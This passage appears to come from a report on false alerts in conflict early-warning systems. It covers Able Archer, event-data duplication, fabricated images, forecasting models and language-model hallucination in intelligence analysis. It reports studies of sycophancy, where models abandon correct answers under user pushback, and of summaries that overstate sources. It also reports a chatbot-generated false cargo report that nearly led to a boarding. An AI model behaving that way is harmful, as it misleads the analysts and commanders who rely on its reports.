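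There is a good case against this. An American expert asked several senior Soviet political and military officials about Able Archer, and none of them had heard of it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, took the broader war scare seriously in his memoirs but did not mention the exercise. The urgent telegram is missing from the KGB documents that Gordievsky published. According to an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, only selected Soviet units had raised their readiness, which suggested that Moscow did not think a NATO attack was possible at the time. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, described Moscow as "playing up" the danger of war and not expecting a military confrontation soon.

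The East German files add to these doubts. The Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), dated 7 November, the day the exercise began, records the KGB's head of foreign intelligence explaining that work on RYAN continues but that there are no central decisions yet. The KGB did not create its coordinating unit until July 1984, and the Stasi began systematic collection only in 1985. Such an unfinished system seems unlikely to have brought the Soviet Union to the brink of war by itself. But KGB stations had been sending reports for two years by the time of the exercise, and those reports could have frightened Soviet leaders without passing through a coordinating unit.

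Fischer takes a position between the two. He thinks the fear was real and the response "panicky but not paranoid", but that Able Archer made more of an impression in Washington than in Moscow. He also stresses that American forces had given Soviet intelligence something to report. From February 1981, American aircraft flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. They did this at irregular intervals to be more unsettling. In April 1983, navy planes carried out a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. Reports of these flights were accurate, but it was a mistake to treat the flights as preparation for a surprise attack.

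There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an attack in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that they came close to launching one during Able Archer. The second claim depends heavily on Gordievsky's telegram and on a limited military alert, which a cautious general staff might also order during any large NATO exercise. Soviet archives could settle this, but the relevant files remain closed.

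In the May 1984 estimate, American analysts did look for signs of peace, and they correctly observed that the Soviet armed forces as a whole had not prepared for war. But they wrongly treated this as strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack. Frightened leaders might also have held back to avoid provoking one. The board thought the estimate far too confident, given how little the United States knew about decisions in the Kremlin. It recommended that analysts write out each main explanation, with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Doing this before collection starts would also help collectors know which observations could distinguish an exercise from an attack.

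### News reports counted as events

Many modern forecasting systems use event data. Software can extract this data from news stories, recording a report of a bombing as an attack. If 60 websites carry the same news agency story, the software may create 60 records. Later articles about the funerals, the arrests and the first anniversary can add more, some with the wrong date. A system that raises an alert at 50 attack records a week would then raise one because of a single bombing.

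In May 2014, the American data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT, a machine-coded database of world news, to show how kidnapping in Nigeria had changed. It treated GDELT's records as separate kidnappings. Critics objected that GDELT records media reports, so many records could describe the same crime, and FiveThirtyEight published a correction accepting the point. The armed group Boko Haram had abducted more than 200 schoolgirls from the Nigerian town of Chibok in April, which drew worldwide coverage. A rise in the number of records could reflect that coverage as much as any rise in kidnapping.

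*Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang et al., 2016), published in *Science*, found major problems with the reliability and validity of GDELT and of ICEWS, a similar database built for the US military. Reliability here means that different systems agree about the same events, and validity means that a record corresponds to something that happened. The main test used protests, and many of GDELT's protest records did not describe a protest.

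The first step in cleaning the data is removing duplicates. A simple rule merges all records that share a date, place, event type and participants. This rule will also merge two real shellings of the same town on one day, and it will miss a duplicate if one newspaper names the village and another names the district. Developers have to choose between these errors. A rule that merges more records is not always better, because losing the second shelling may hide the escalation that a warning system is supposed to detect.

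Heavier coverage is harder to correct for because it can add reports of previously unrecorded events as well as copies. When foreign reporters arrive in a country, they write about small clashes that nobody would have recorded a month earlier. When they leave, or the government cuts off the internet, recorded clashes may fall even if the fighting continues. The usual adjustment divides the number of conflict reports by the number of all reports from the same country. If a country produces 10,000 articles in January, 200 about fighting, and 20,000 in February, 400 about fighting, the raw count doubles but the share stays at 2%.

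This adjustment can also hide a real escalation. If the extra 10,000 articles appeared because a war was starting, and most covered refugees and diplomacy, the share could stay flat while the fighting got worse. Analysts are safer if they also follow a fixed group of news outlets that published steadily throughout the period. If those outlets report more fighting too, the increase is less likely to come from new reporters. Analysts can also compare the machine's counts with hand-coded data such as UCDP's, although these depend partly on the same journalism.

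None of these repairs shows how many errors remain. To estimate that, someone has to compare a random sample of records with the original articles. If 60 of 200 sampled records are wrong, the error rate in the whole database is about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. The comparison takes one person a few days and is probably the most useful check for the effort involved. The sample should include records from the weeks in which the system raised alerts, because duplicates and misdated stories are likely to cluster there. Checking records won't reveal events that the software missed, so the checker also needs to read a sample of articles that produced no record.

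Language models can make some of this work easier. Older coding software mostly matched words and grammatical patterns, and could easily mistake a football team's "attack" for a real one. A language model can use the whole article to distinguish a new bombing from the anniversary of an old one, and can often recognise two differently worded accounts of the same clash. But it relies on the same news reports, so it cannot identify a battle that nobody reported. It may also supply a date or death toll that the article does not contain. Developers need a new hand-checked sample each time they change the model, because a new version may recognise more events, which would look like a sudden rise in violence on the day of the update.

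### Planted and fabricated information

Errors in news data are mostly accidental, but an opponent can also put false information into a warning system on purpose. During the war scare, the United States may have unintentionally helped frighten the KGB this way. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quotes the FBI on double agents, whom the Soviets believed to be their spies but American agencies controlled. The agencies gave them material to pass on to keep them credible, and some of it could be read as a sign that the United States intended to strike first. Nobody linked these operations to the Soviet search for signs of attack, so American officials had little chance of noticing the danger.

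Today the same thing can happen with much less effort, because many monitoring systems collect images and posts from public websites. On 22 May 2023, a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by accounts with paid verification badges. American share prices dipped briefly, then recovered after the local fire department announced that there had been no explosion. A system that turned popular posts into event data could have recorded an attack on the US military's headquarters.

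Software that detects AI-generated images is of limited help. It misses some fakes, and it cannot catch a genuine photograph of a different explosion, which is an older and easier way to deceive people. It is more useful to check who posted the picture first, whether a copy existed before the supposed event, and whether the buildings match the place. The best evidence against the Pentagon picture was the lack of others, because a large explosion in a busy suburb of Washington would have produced hundreds of photographs from different angles within minutes. The same test is nearly useless for a remote border post, where there may only ever be one picture.

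New material from unknown accounts should stay out of the automatic count until something independent supports it, such as a satellite image, a seismic reading or a reporter on the scene. Ten accounts sharing the same picture do not provide independent support. The system should also record where each item came from, so that operators can remove a fake, or an exercise message that has leaked into live data, along with everything derived from it.

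Each filter against deception will also remove some true reports. Stalin's behaviour in 1941 is an extreme example. German counter-intelligence had presented the build-up in the east as preparation for an invasion of Britain. Stalin knew that enemies could feed false reports to his agents, and he rejected accurate warnings along with the false ones. He preferred indirect signs that nobody could fake, such as the price of mutton, but these misled him too. Developers should therefore test each filter on past attacks as well as on past fakes.

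## Building the forecasting model

A model can raise false alerts even when its data are accurate, because it has to assume that the future will resemble the past in some way. Conflict forecasts mostly assume that places with recent violence will see more of it. Anomaly detectors assume that unusual activity is a sign of trouble. Both assumptions hold often enough to be useful, but the first fails when a war winds down, and the second when an army holds an exercise.

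### Why alerts continue after violence falls

Recent violence is usually the best single predictor of future violence. Fighting leaves behind weapons, grievances and unemployed soldiers, and some people profit from keeping it going. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) found that models using only recent violence matched or beat more complex ones across several countries. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a far more elaborate model of conflict deaths, and its predictions also rested mainly on recent violence and its spread between neighbouring areas.

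Von der Maase (2025), in *The Currents of Conflict*, a working paper from PRIO, estimated how long the influence of past violence lasts. He used only UCDP's monthly counts of deaths in state-based conflict for grid squares in Africa. His method, a Gaussian process, fits smooth curves to data and estimates from the data how quickly the curves can bend. He gave each square a long-term trend and a short-term trend. In the long-term trend, the correlation between two months that are d months apart is

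exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, came out at about 122 months. Two months a year apart therefore have a correlation of 0.995, so the long-term trend barely moves in a year. The short-term trend follows a slightly different formula with a length scale of about 4 months, and its correlation over a year is only about 0.04. A forecast for next month can draw on both trends, but a forecast for next year depends almost entirely on the long one.

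This simple approach performed almost as well as the full 2019 version of VIEWS, which used hundreds more inputs. Von der Maase trained the model on data from 1990 to 2014 and forecast every month from 2015 to 2017. The model's average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve in one number, was 0.270, compared with 0.277 for VIEWS.

The forecasts were good for January to March 2015 and much worse for April. Nigerian forces had begun an offensive against Boko Haram in February, and by April they had mostly confined the group to the Sambisa Forest. Violence in north-eastern Nigeria fell, but the model still predicted it there, so false alerts rose. That month it also missed violence that had spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan.

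The model received no data after December 2014, so its forecasts could not account for the offensive. A system with monthly updates would have detected the decline sooner. Von der Maase also set the alert threshold at only 6%, so that the number of alerts would roughly match the number of violent squares in the last month of training. If the probabilities were calibrated, about 94 of every 100 squares just above that threshold would have no violence anyway.

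He argues that some of these false alerts marked real danger. Violence later returned to north-eastern Nigeria, and he concludes that the long-term risk there "never waned". That risk is a good reason for an aid agency to keep its warehouse in the region, but a much weaker defence of an alert for April, since almost any alert in a long war will look right if the user waits long enough. The argument would be stronger with a count of how many of April's quiet squares saw deaths within, say, a year. A forecast could also show long-term and short-term risk separately, so that users could see when the first is high but the second is falling.

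The end of a very large war causes the worst errors. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) compared its own model with several simple forecasts for Africa and the Middle East. One of these assumed that deaths in each square would stay close to the last observed figure. Its error score for 2019 was 0.14, against 0.10 for the paper's model. For 2023 it was 9.75, against 0.21. The simple forecast for 2023 in effect repeated the figures from October 2022 for all twelve months. The likeliest cause of the error is Ethiopia, where extremely heavy fighting in Tigray ended with a truce in November 2022.

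### First outbreaks in peaceful countries

A model that relies on past violence has almost no information to use in a country that has been at peace for years. Mueller and Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction. They tested models that used conflict history, news text or both, on all countries and on the hard cases, which had been at peace for at least ten years. The history model used only three numbers for each country: the time since the last month with any deaths, with at least 50 deaths and with at least 500 deaths. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each model.

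| Inputs | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The text came from more than four million articles in three newspapers and two news services. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, sorted their content into 30 topics. Mueller and Rauh then calculated each topic's share of the news about a country each month. Before a first outbreak, the share of news about terrorism was almost twice its usual level, while topics such as trade and the economy received less coverage than usual. The combined model relied on conflict history where there was any and on the news where there was none. For outbreaks more than 30 months after the last violence, news text alone did better than history alone.

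This is a real advance, but it would still produce many false alerts. A model with an area under the curve of 0.79 could, for example, catch half of all first outbreaks while raising alerts in 13% of quiet months. At a base rate of 0.2%, only about 1 alert in 130 would be right. The estimate of 0.79 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.86, because there were few hard cases to test.

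News text also causes false alerts. Newspapers may write more about terrorism in a country because of a trial or an anniversary, or stop covering trade because of an election. The model learns that these shifts in coverage often come before violence, but not what caused them.

*The Hard Problem of Conflict Forecasting* (Wannefors, 2026), a September conference paper, looks at early signs of violence and at prevention as ways to predict the start of armed conflict. Early violence should be a stronger signal than a change in the news, but it leaves less time to act.

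### Background indicators

A model can also use facts about the country, such as its income, geography, population and political institutions. Many of these are associated with war, but most change slowly. A poor country with weak institutions looks much the same in a month when war breaks out as in the hundred months before it. A model that gives such facts a lot of weight will keep warning about the same countries, and most of its alerts in any given month will be false.

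Mueller and Rauh tried adding political institutions, child mortality and conflicts in neighbouring countries to their model, and separately the prices of 60 commodities that countries export. Neither set consistently improved the forecasts. Many studies by economists have linked commodity prices to conflict, but a real cause can still be a poor predictor if it also occurs in many places where no war follows.

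In *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) grouped reports of violence in Africa into 5,659 chains of related events and described each chain with 22 indicators of climate, economy, geography, infrastructure and population. An algorithm sorted the chains into three types: major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic or spillover violence. The researchers then tested whether knowing a chain's type helped predict how large the conflict became, measured by deaths, duration or area.

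*Data-driven conflict classification exposes weak predictive indicators*, published in Royal Society Open Science, found that knowing a conflict's type hardly reduced uncertainty about its size. That uncertainty was about 1.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and knowing the type removed less than 0.1 bits. Models trained on each type separately were generally less accurate than one trained on all the conflicts together. In that sense the indicators "hurt", as an earlier version of the paper with a stronger title put it, though part of the loss may have come from giving each model fewer examples.

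The result concerns only the size of conflicts that had already begun, and there is some evidence that background indicators help predict outbreaks. In the VIEWS results that von der Maase reproduces, adding social and geographic data to conflict history raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.892 to 0.923, although average precision barely changed, from 0.225 to 0.227. The value of an indicator may also depend on the place. Iacus and colleagues found that climate stress was a main driver of their forecasts in some conflict regions and only amplified other risks elsewhere. A model that applies a single rule about drought to a whole continent could easily produce false alerts in regions where drought matters less.

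Developers should keep a background indicator only if it improves forecasts on new data, and should test separately whether it helps predict when violence will occur and where.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection learns only what is normal, so it does not need examples of past attacks, which are scarce. Suppose that between 10 and 30 trucks leave a military base on almost every ordinary day. A detector trained on a year of data from the base can flag any day outside that range. In principle, it can therefore detect a kind of preparation that nobody has seen before.

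If the range covers 99% of ordinary days, the detector will flag the other 1%, which is only three or four days a year for one base. But a warning centre may follow hundreds of such indicators, including ship movements, radio traffic, fuel deliveries and flights.

With 500 indicators, the expected number of flags on an ordinary day is 500 × 0.01, or five. If the indicators are independent, the chance of no flags is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 99.3%. An analyst who treats a single flag as an alert will have a false alert nearly every day, even though each flag marks a real departure from the normal range.

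One remedy is to make each indicator stricter. Keeping the chance of any flag on an ordinary day at 1% would require each indicator to flag only about one ordinary day in 50,000, or one every 137 years. Nobody has enough records to set such a strict limit reliably, and the limit would miss many real preparations.

Another remedy is to wait for several flags at once. If the indicators were independent, 12 or more would flag together on only about two ordinary days a year. But real indicators often share a cause, as the KGB's did. A storm, for example, can keep ships in port and ground aircraft on the same day. The average is still five flags a day, but they come in clusters, with none on many days and perhaps 50 on a few.

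Military exercises are the most important of these shared causes. When a division goes on exercise, hundreds of trucks leave their bases, trains carry tanks, field hospitals open and radio traffic increases. A detector that flags this activity as unusual is correct, and the mistake comes when someone assumes that unusual activity is hostile. If an army holds four large exercises a year and attacks a neighbour once every 50 years, a detector that catches every exercise and every attack will flag 200 exercises for each attack.

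Developers can reduce false alerts from military exercises by giving the detector a calendar of announced exercises, so that it compares this autumn's manoeuvres with last autumn's instead of with an ordinary week. But an attacker can then disguise preparations for an invasion as an exercise. In February 2022, Russian troops were in Belarus for an announced joint exercise, and some of them invaded Ukraine from there a few days after it was due to end. A detector trained to ignore exercises would have ignored part of the invasion force.

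The system should therefore use the exercise calendar to change the explanation attached to a flag, but keep the flag so that an analyst can compare the movement's size, equipment and timing with those of earlier exercises. An anomaly detector can help an analyst decide where to look, but estimating the probability of an attack also requires evidence of how often that kind of anomaly comes before one.

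### When the past is a poor guide

Every trained model relies on relationships that held in its training data, and war changes those relationships. Iacus and colleagues describe violence data as "highly non-stationary", meaning averages and patterns from one period do not carry over to the next.

In Afghanistan in 2020, for example, a large group of Taliban fighters near a provincial capital was a sign of a possible attack. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the same fighters in the same place could be the city's garrison. A model that had learned the earlier pattern would have raised false alerts until someone changed it, even if its data on the fighters' positions were accurate.

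New weapons can have the same effect. Suppose that in earlier wars, units usually left their barracks and dispersed shortly before an offensive. Commanders who fear drone attacks may now disperse their units as a routine precaution. A model trained on those earlier wars would misclassify this precaution as preparation for an attack. It could also miss a long-range drone raid, which doesn't require tanks at the border.

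Sometimes the warning signs stay the same but attacks become rarer. *Against Predictive Optimization* describes a similar problem with a tool that American criminal courts used to assess defendants before trial. The tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in that data. The tool's risk thresholds were badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people. A conflict model trained on countries with frequent wars could likewise give too many warnings about a peaceful region.

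Modellers sometimes create this gap on purpose. Because wars are rare, they may discard most of the peaceful cases so that the model has enough conflict to learn from. *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, a study of disputes between pairs of countries, trained models on 9,736 monthly cases, half peaceful and half in conflict. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but its raw probabilities then apply to a world where half of all months have a conflict.

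Modellers can convert the model's outputs back to probabilities that reflect how often conflict occurs. If the training data contained equal numbers of conflict and non-conflict cases, they multiply the model's odds by the real odds of conflict. If conflict occurs in 1 month out of 1,000, the real odds are 1 to 999. A raw output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A user who saw only the raw figure would think that an attack was almost certain.

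### Ways to reduce false alerts

Several changes to the model can help. The simplest is to give users a full range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a yes or no. Mittermaier and colleagues built such a model at a crisis-warning centre of the German armed forces' university in Munich. One part of the model, made up of many decision trees, estimates the probability that anyone will die in a grid square in a given month. A second part, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die. The model then draws 1,000 possible outcomes for each square. If the probability of any deaths is 3%, 970 outcomes are zero and the other 30 come from the estimated range of death tolls.

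A user can see the chance of at least 1 death, or of at least 100, and set a threshold for each. In tests on 2018 to 2023, the model beat almost all the simple forecasts in almost every year, but usually by a small margin. In 2023, its error score was 0.215, while a forecast of no deaths anywhere scored 0.224. Nearly all squares have no deaths, so most of the score comes from them. After checking with simulated data, the researchers concluded that such small differences reflected real improvements.

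The model still produced false alerts. It gave raised probabilities to whole clusters of squares near active fighting, but people died in only some of them. It was better at predicting where deaths would occur than when, and the ranges it produced were still wide. This kind of forecast shows the uncertainty that a yes-or-no alert leaves out, but anyone deciding whether to send an evacuation plane must still turn it into a yes or no.

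Averaging several models helps when their errors differ. If three models put the risk in a district at 2%, 3% and 25%, the average is 10%, so the one outlier no longer triggers an alert set at 20%. In the VIEWS results for 2015 to 2017, the average precision of the combined forecast was 0.277, against 0.245 for the best single model that von der Maase lists. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. If they all learned from the same history of violence, they will probably all keep forecasting a high risk in north-eastern Nigeria after the fighting moves elsewhere. And if the model with the 25% estimate was the only one to detect a real change, averaging will hide it.

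Simple baselines help check whether a complicated model is worth using. A developer can compare the model with a forecast that repeats last month's deaths, one that uses the past year's, and one that predicts no deaths at all. If the complicated model raises more false alerts than these at the same recall, users are better off without it. Several baselines are needed because the forecast based on the last observed month performed respectably in 2019 but terribly in 2023. Chadefaux and Schincariol go further and recommend simple models based on recent violence as the main forecast. That seems sensible for places already at war, but the results for hard cases show that such a model would be almost useless for predicting a first outbreak.

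Retraining lets a model learn from recent events. Mueller and Rauh retrained theirs every month on the latest news and violence, and re-estimated the news topics each time. This helps with gradual change, but the training data still lag behind events because a model can learn only from cases whose outcome is known. Mittermaier and colleagues, for example, forecast December 2018 using data up to October 2017, 14 months earlier. The newest case they could train on was from August 2016, because its outcome 14 months later had only just become known. A new tactic that appeared in 2017 could change the model's inputs, but the model would have no training cases showing what followed those changes.

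Frequent retraining can also make an anomaly detector miss a gradual build-up. If an army adds a few trucks at a border base every week and the detector updates its baseline every month, it may never flag the increase. A second detector with a fixed baseline from an earlier year would catch the build-up, but it would produce more false alerts as ordinary activity changes.

Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that a system could also withhold a forecast when the uncertainty is too high or the situation differs too much from its training data. This would prevent some false alerts in unfamiliar situations, but those are often the situations where officials most want a forecast. The display would have to show "no forecast" clearly, because officials would probably assume that a blank square on a risk map means the area is safe.

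## Using language models to analyse intelligence

Language models sometimes state false information as if it were fact, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a model can describe a shipment of missiles that never took place, in the style of an official report. A statistical forecast can give the wrong probability of an attack, but it cannot produce a false report of this kind.

### The Chinese ship report

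In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

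A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about information on a ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

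Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and others confirmed that American aircraft were in the air. Officials then examined the evidence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation before anyone boarded.

The public does not know the ship's name, the date of the incident or what the ship was carrying. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding.

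Retellings also differ on how the secret and public material came together. *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in the Indian Express, reports that the analyst gave the chatbot both, but in most others, the chatbot combined them. The difference matters because an analyst who chose the material may have left out the document that would have corrected the mistake, whereas if the chatbot searched the secret files itself, the analyst may never have seen what it relied on.

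Officials had apparently not confirmed the story by early October. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had demanded investigations and asked for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia also cited the ship in a letter to President Trump and asked for a briefing by 11 November. Both letters rely on public reports, so they add no evidence that the story is true, though they show that Congress takes it seriously.

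If CNN's account is right, the case shows how far a hallucination can spread once it is in a formal report. It is not evidence of how well language models forecast, because the false claim was about a ship's cargo at the time and nobody had asked for the probability of an attack. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were sound that spring. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no number.

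The case still matters for forecasting because warnings of attack depend on the same kind of claim. Suppose attacks come in 1 month out of 1,000, and analysts find evidence of missiles moving to a border in half of the months before an attack and in 0.1% of quiet months. The likelihood ratio is 500, so such a finding raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 33%.

Suppose that analysts use a language model to read the incoming documents, and the model invents such a finding in 2% of months. The finding will then appear in about 51% of months before an attack and 2.1% of quiet ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 24, and the probability of an attack after the finding to about 2.4%. A commander who still takes the finding to mean a 33% chance of attack will overestimate the probability by a factor of 14. Even a fairly low rate of invention can therefore ruin the most valuable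 kind of evidence, because its value depends on how rarely it appears by mistake.

### How the errors arise

Nobody outside the military knows which mechanism produced the false cargo. Researchers have documented several that could have, and more than one may have contributed.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one. If a manifest lists "vacuum pumps" and the surrounding documents discuss Iran's nuclear programme, a sentence about uranium enrichment is a very plausible continuation. Enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, but so do food factories. The manifest doesn't show which buyer the pumps are for, and the model may fill that gap with whichever detail sounds most likely.

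Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests make this worse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The paper proposes a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the user requires. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

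p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is the same reasoning as the cost rule for alert thresholds, applied to single statements. It only helps if the model's internal estimate of p is any good, and for obscure facts it may not be.

Models can also fail to distinguish strong sources from weak ones. An analyst knows that an intercepted phone call between two port officials deserves more weight than an anonymous post about the same ship. A model receives both as text, and its answer may not reflect a reliability grade even when one is included. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. How closely a page matched the question strongly affected the answers, while features that people look for, such as scientific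 references, had little effect.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested how well several families of models forecast events after their training data ended, with and without news articles. The news improved forecasts on some subjects and made them worse on others. The harmful patterns included giving too much weight to rumours and the most recent reports, and "definition drift", in which the model answers a slightly different question from the one asked. For example, a model asked about an invasion might give the probability of any border clash, which is much higher.

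The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Which items on this manifest could be for a nuclear programme?" implies that some are, and models tend to agree with the user. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, disputed three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In about 58% of cases the model changed its answer. Usually this corrected a mistake, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An analyst who already suspects a ship could easily influence a model in the same way without noticing, although nobody has reported what questions the analyst in the Chinese case asked.

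The same question can also get different answers on different days. Software usually picks each token partly at random, and setting the randomness to zero does not fully prevent this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness at zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server handled requests in batches of varying size, which changed the rounding of the arithmetic.

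That difference was harmless, but the choice between "industrial" and "nuclear" might also depend on a tiny difference in probability. Suppose a model labels a cargo nuclear in 30% of runs. An analyst who asks the question once has a 30% chance of seeing that answer, but one who asks it in five different wordings and keeps the most interesting reply has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5). Running the question ten times and reporting the split would show that the answer is unstable, but would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

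A language model can remove expressions of doubt when it rewrites text. For example, a first draft might say that some items on a ship "may be consistent with" enrichment, and the model's rewrite might say that the ship "is carrying" enrichment equipment. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The worst models stated conclusions more broadly than the original in up to 73% of cases. Model summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise, and asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more. The study covered scientific texts, but intelligence reports also depend on words such as "some" and "may" to limit their claims.

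In the Chinese ship case, the second use of AI was for this kind of rewriting. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as a report "formatted like any other". The format may have done as much harm as the original mistake, because a commander who would have questioned a chat transcript had no obvious reason to question a standard report.

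### How often models misreport documents

No government has published a hallucination rate for the language models in its intelligence work, so the evidence comes from news, business documents and law. This evidence is probably relevant to secret systems too, because a former senior US official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The largest test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31%, for example when the cited article did not support the claim, and 20% contained major factual errors, including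 invented details and outdated information.

The assistants had to search for their own material, so some of these errors came from finding the wrong article. The hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, removes that step. Vectara gives each model a document, asks for a summary based only on it, and uses a second program to check for unsupported claims. In November 2025 Vectara moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 documents, including long ones on law, medicine and finance. The best of the well-known models put unsupported claims in about 3% of summaries. Several of the most capable models of the time did so in more than 10%, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%.

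These rates depend on Vectara's detector, which can also be wrong, and an unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a model might add that Tehran is the capital of Iran, which is harmless in a summary. However, a stronger model is not necessarily safer for this task. One possible explanation for the result is that models trained to reason at length add more of their own inferences, a habit that helps them solve mathematics problems but is dangerous when they summarise an intercepted call.

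Citations are a weaker check on a language model's answers than they seem. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Some answers cited a real case that did not say what the tool claimed. A busy reader will find this error harder to catch than an invented case, because a quick search confirms that the source exists.

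All these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so current rates may be lower. But the number of errors also depends on how many documents are summarised. If a warning centre summarises 2,000 documents a day and 1% of the summaries contain a serious fabrication, that is 20 faulty summaries a day. Most will concern matters nobody acts on, but a false report of something alarming is far more likely to reach a senior official than a false report that nothing is happening.

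### How well language models forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

The main public comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. People and models forecast events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answer. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from data series, including ACLED's conflict records. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better. The best models had been improving by about 0.016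 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

There is a good case that language models already forecast as well as superforecasters. The *AIA Forecaster* technical report (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event, reconciles them and applies a statistical correction to the final probability. The report says the system equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in a live tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2025, ahead of several hundred people. Models have improved a great deal since both results.

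*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives reasons to expect further gains. A model can read far more than a person and update its forecast as soon as news arrives. The researchers also turned daily news into thousands of practice questions, and found that training on them made a small model about as good as much larger ones. An intelligence agency could do the same with its own archives, which outside forecasters do not have.

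Most of the contrary evidence comes from models tested without those additions. *KalshiBench* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an average difference of 12 percentage points between its stated confidence and its share of correct answers. For GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, the difference was almost 40 points. Only one of the five did better than always predicting the overall base rate.

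The two sets of results are compatible because Bridgewater's system had fresh news, repeated forecasts and a correction for known biases, while the models in *KalshiBench* had only the question. An analyst who types a question into a chatbot is using something closer to the *KalshiBench* models. Agencies would therefore be unwise to quote a superforecaster-level result for a tool that lacks the features that produced it. Even Bridgewater's system did worse than the consensus of liquid prediction markets, although averaging its forecasts with the market consensus beat the markets alone.

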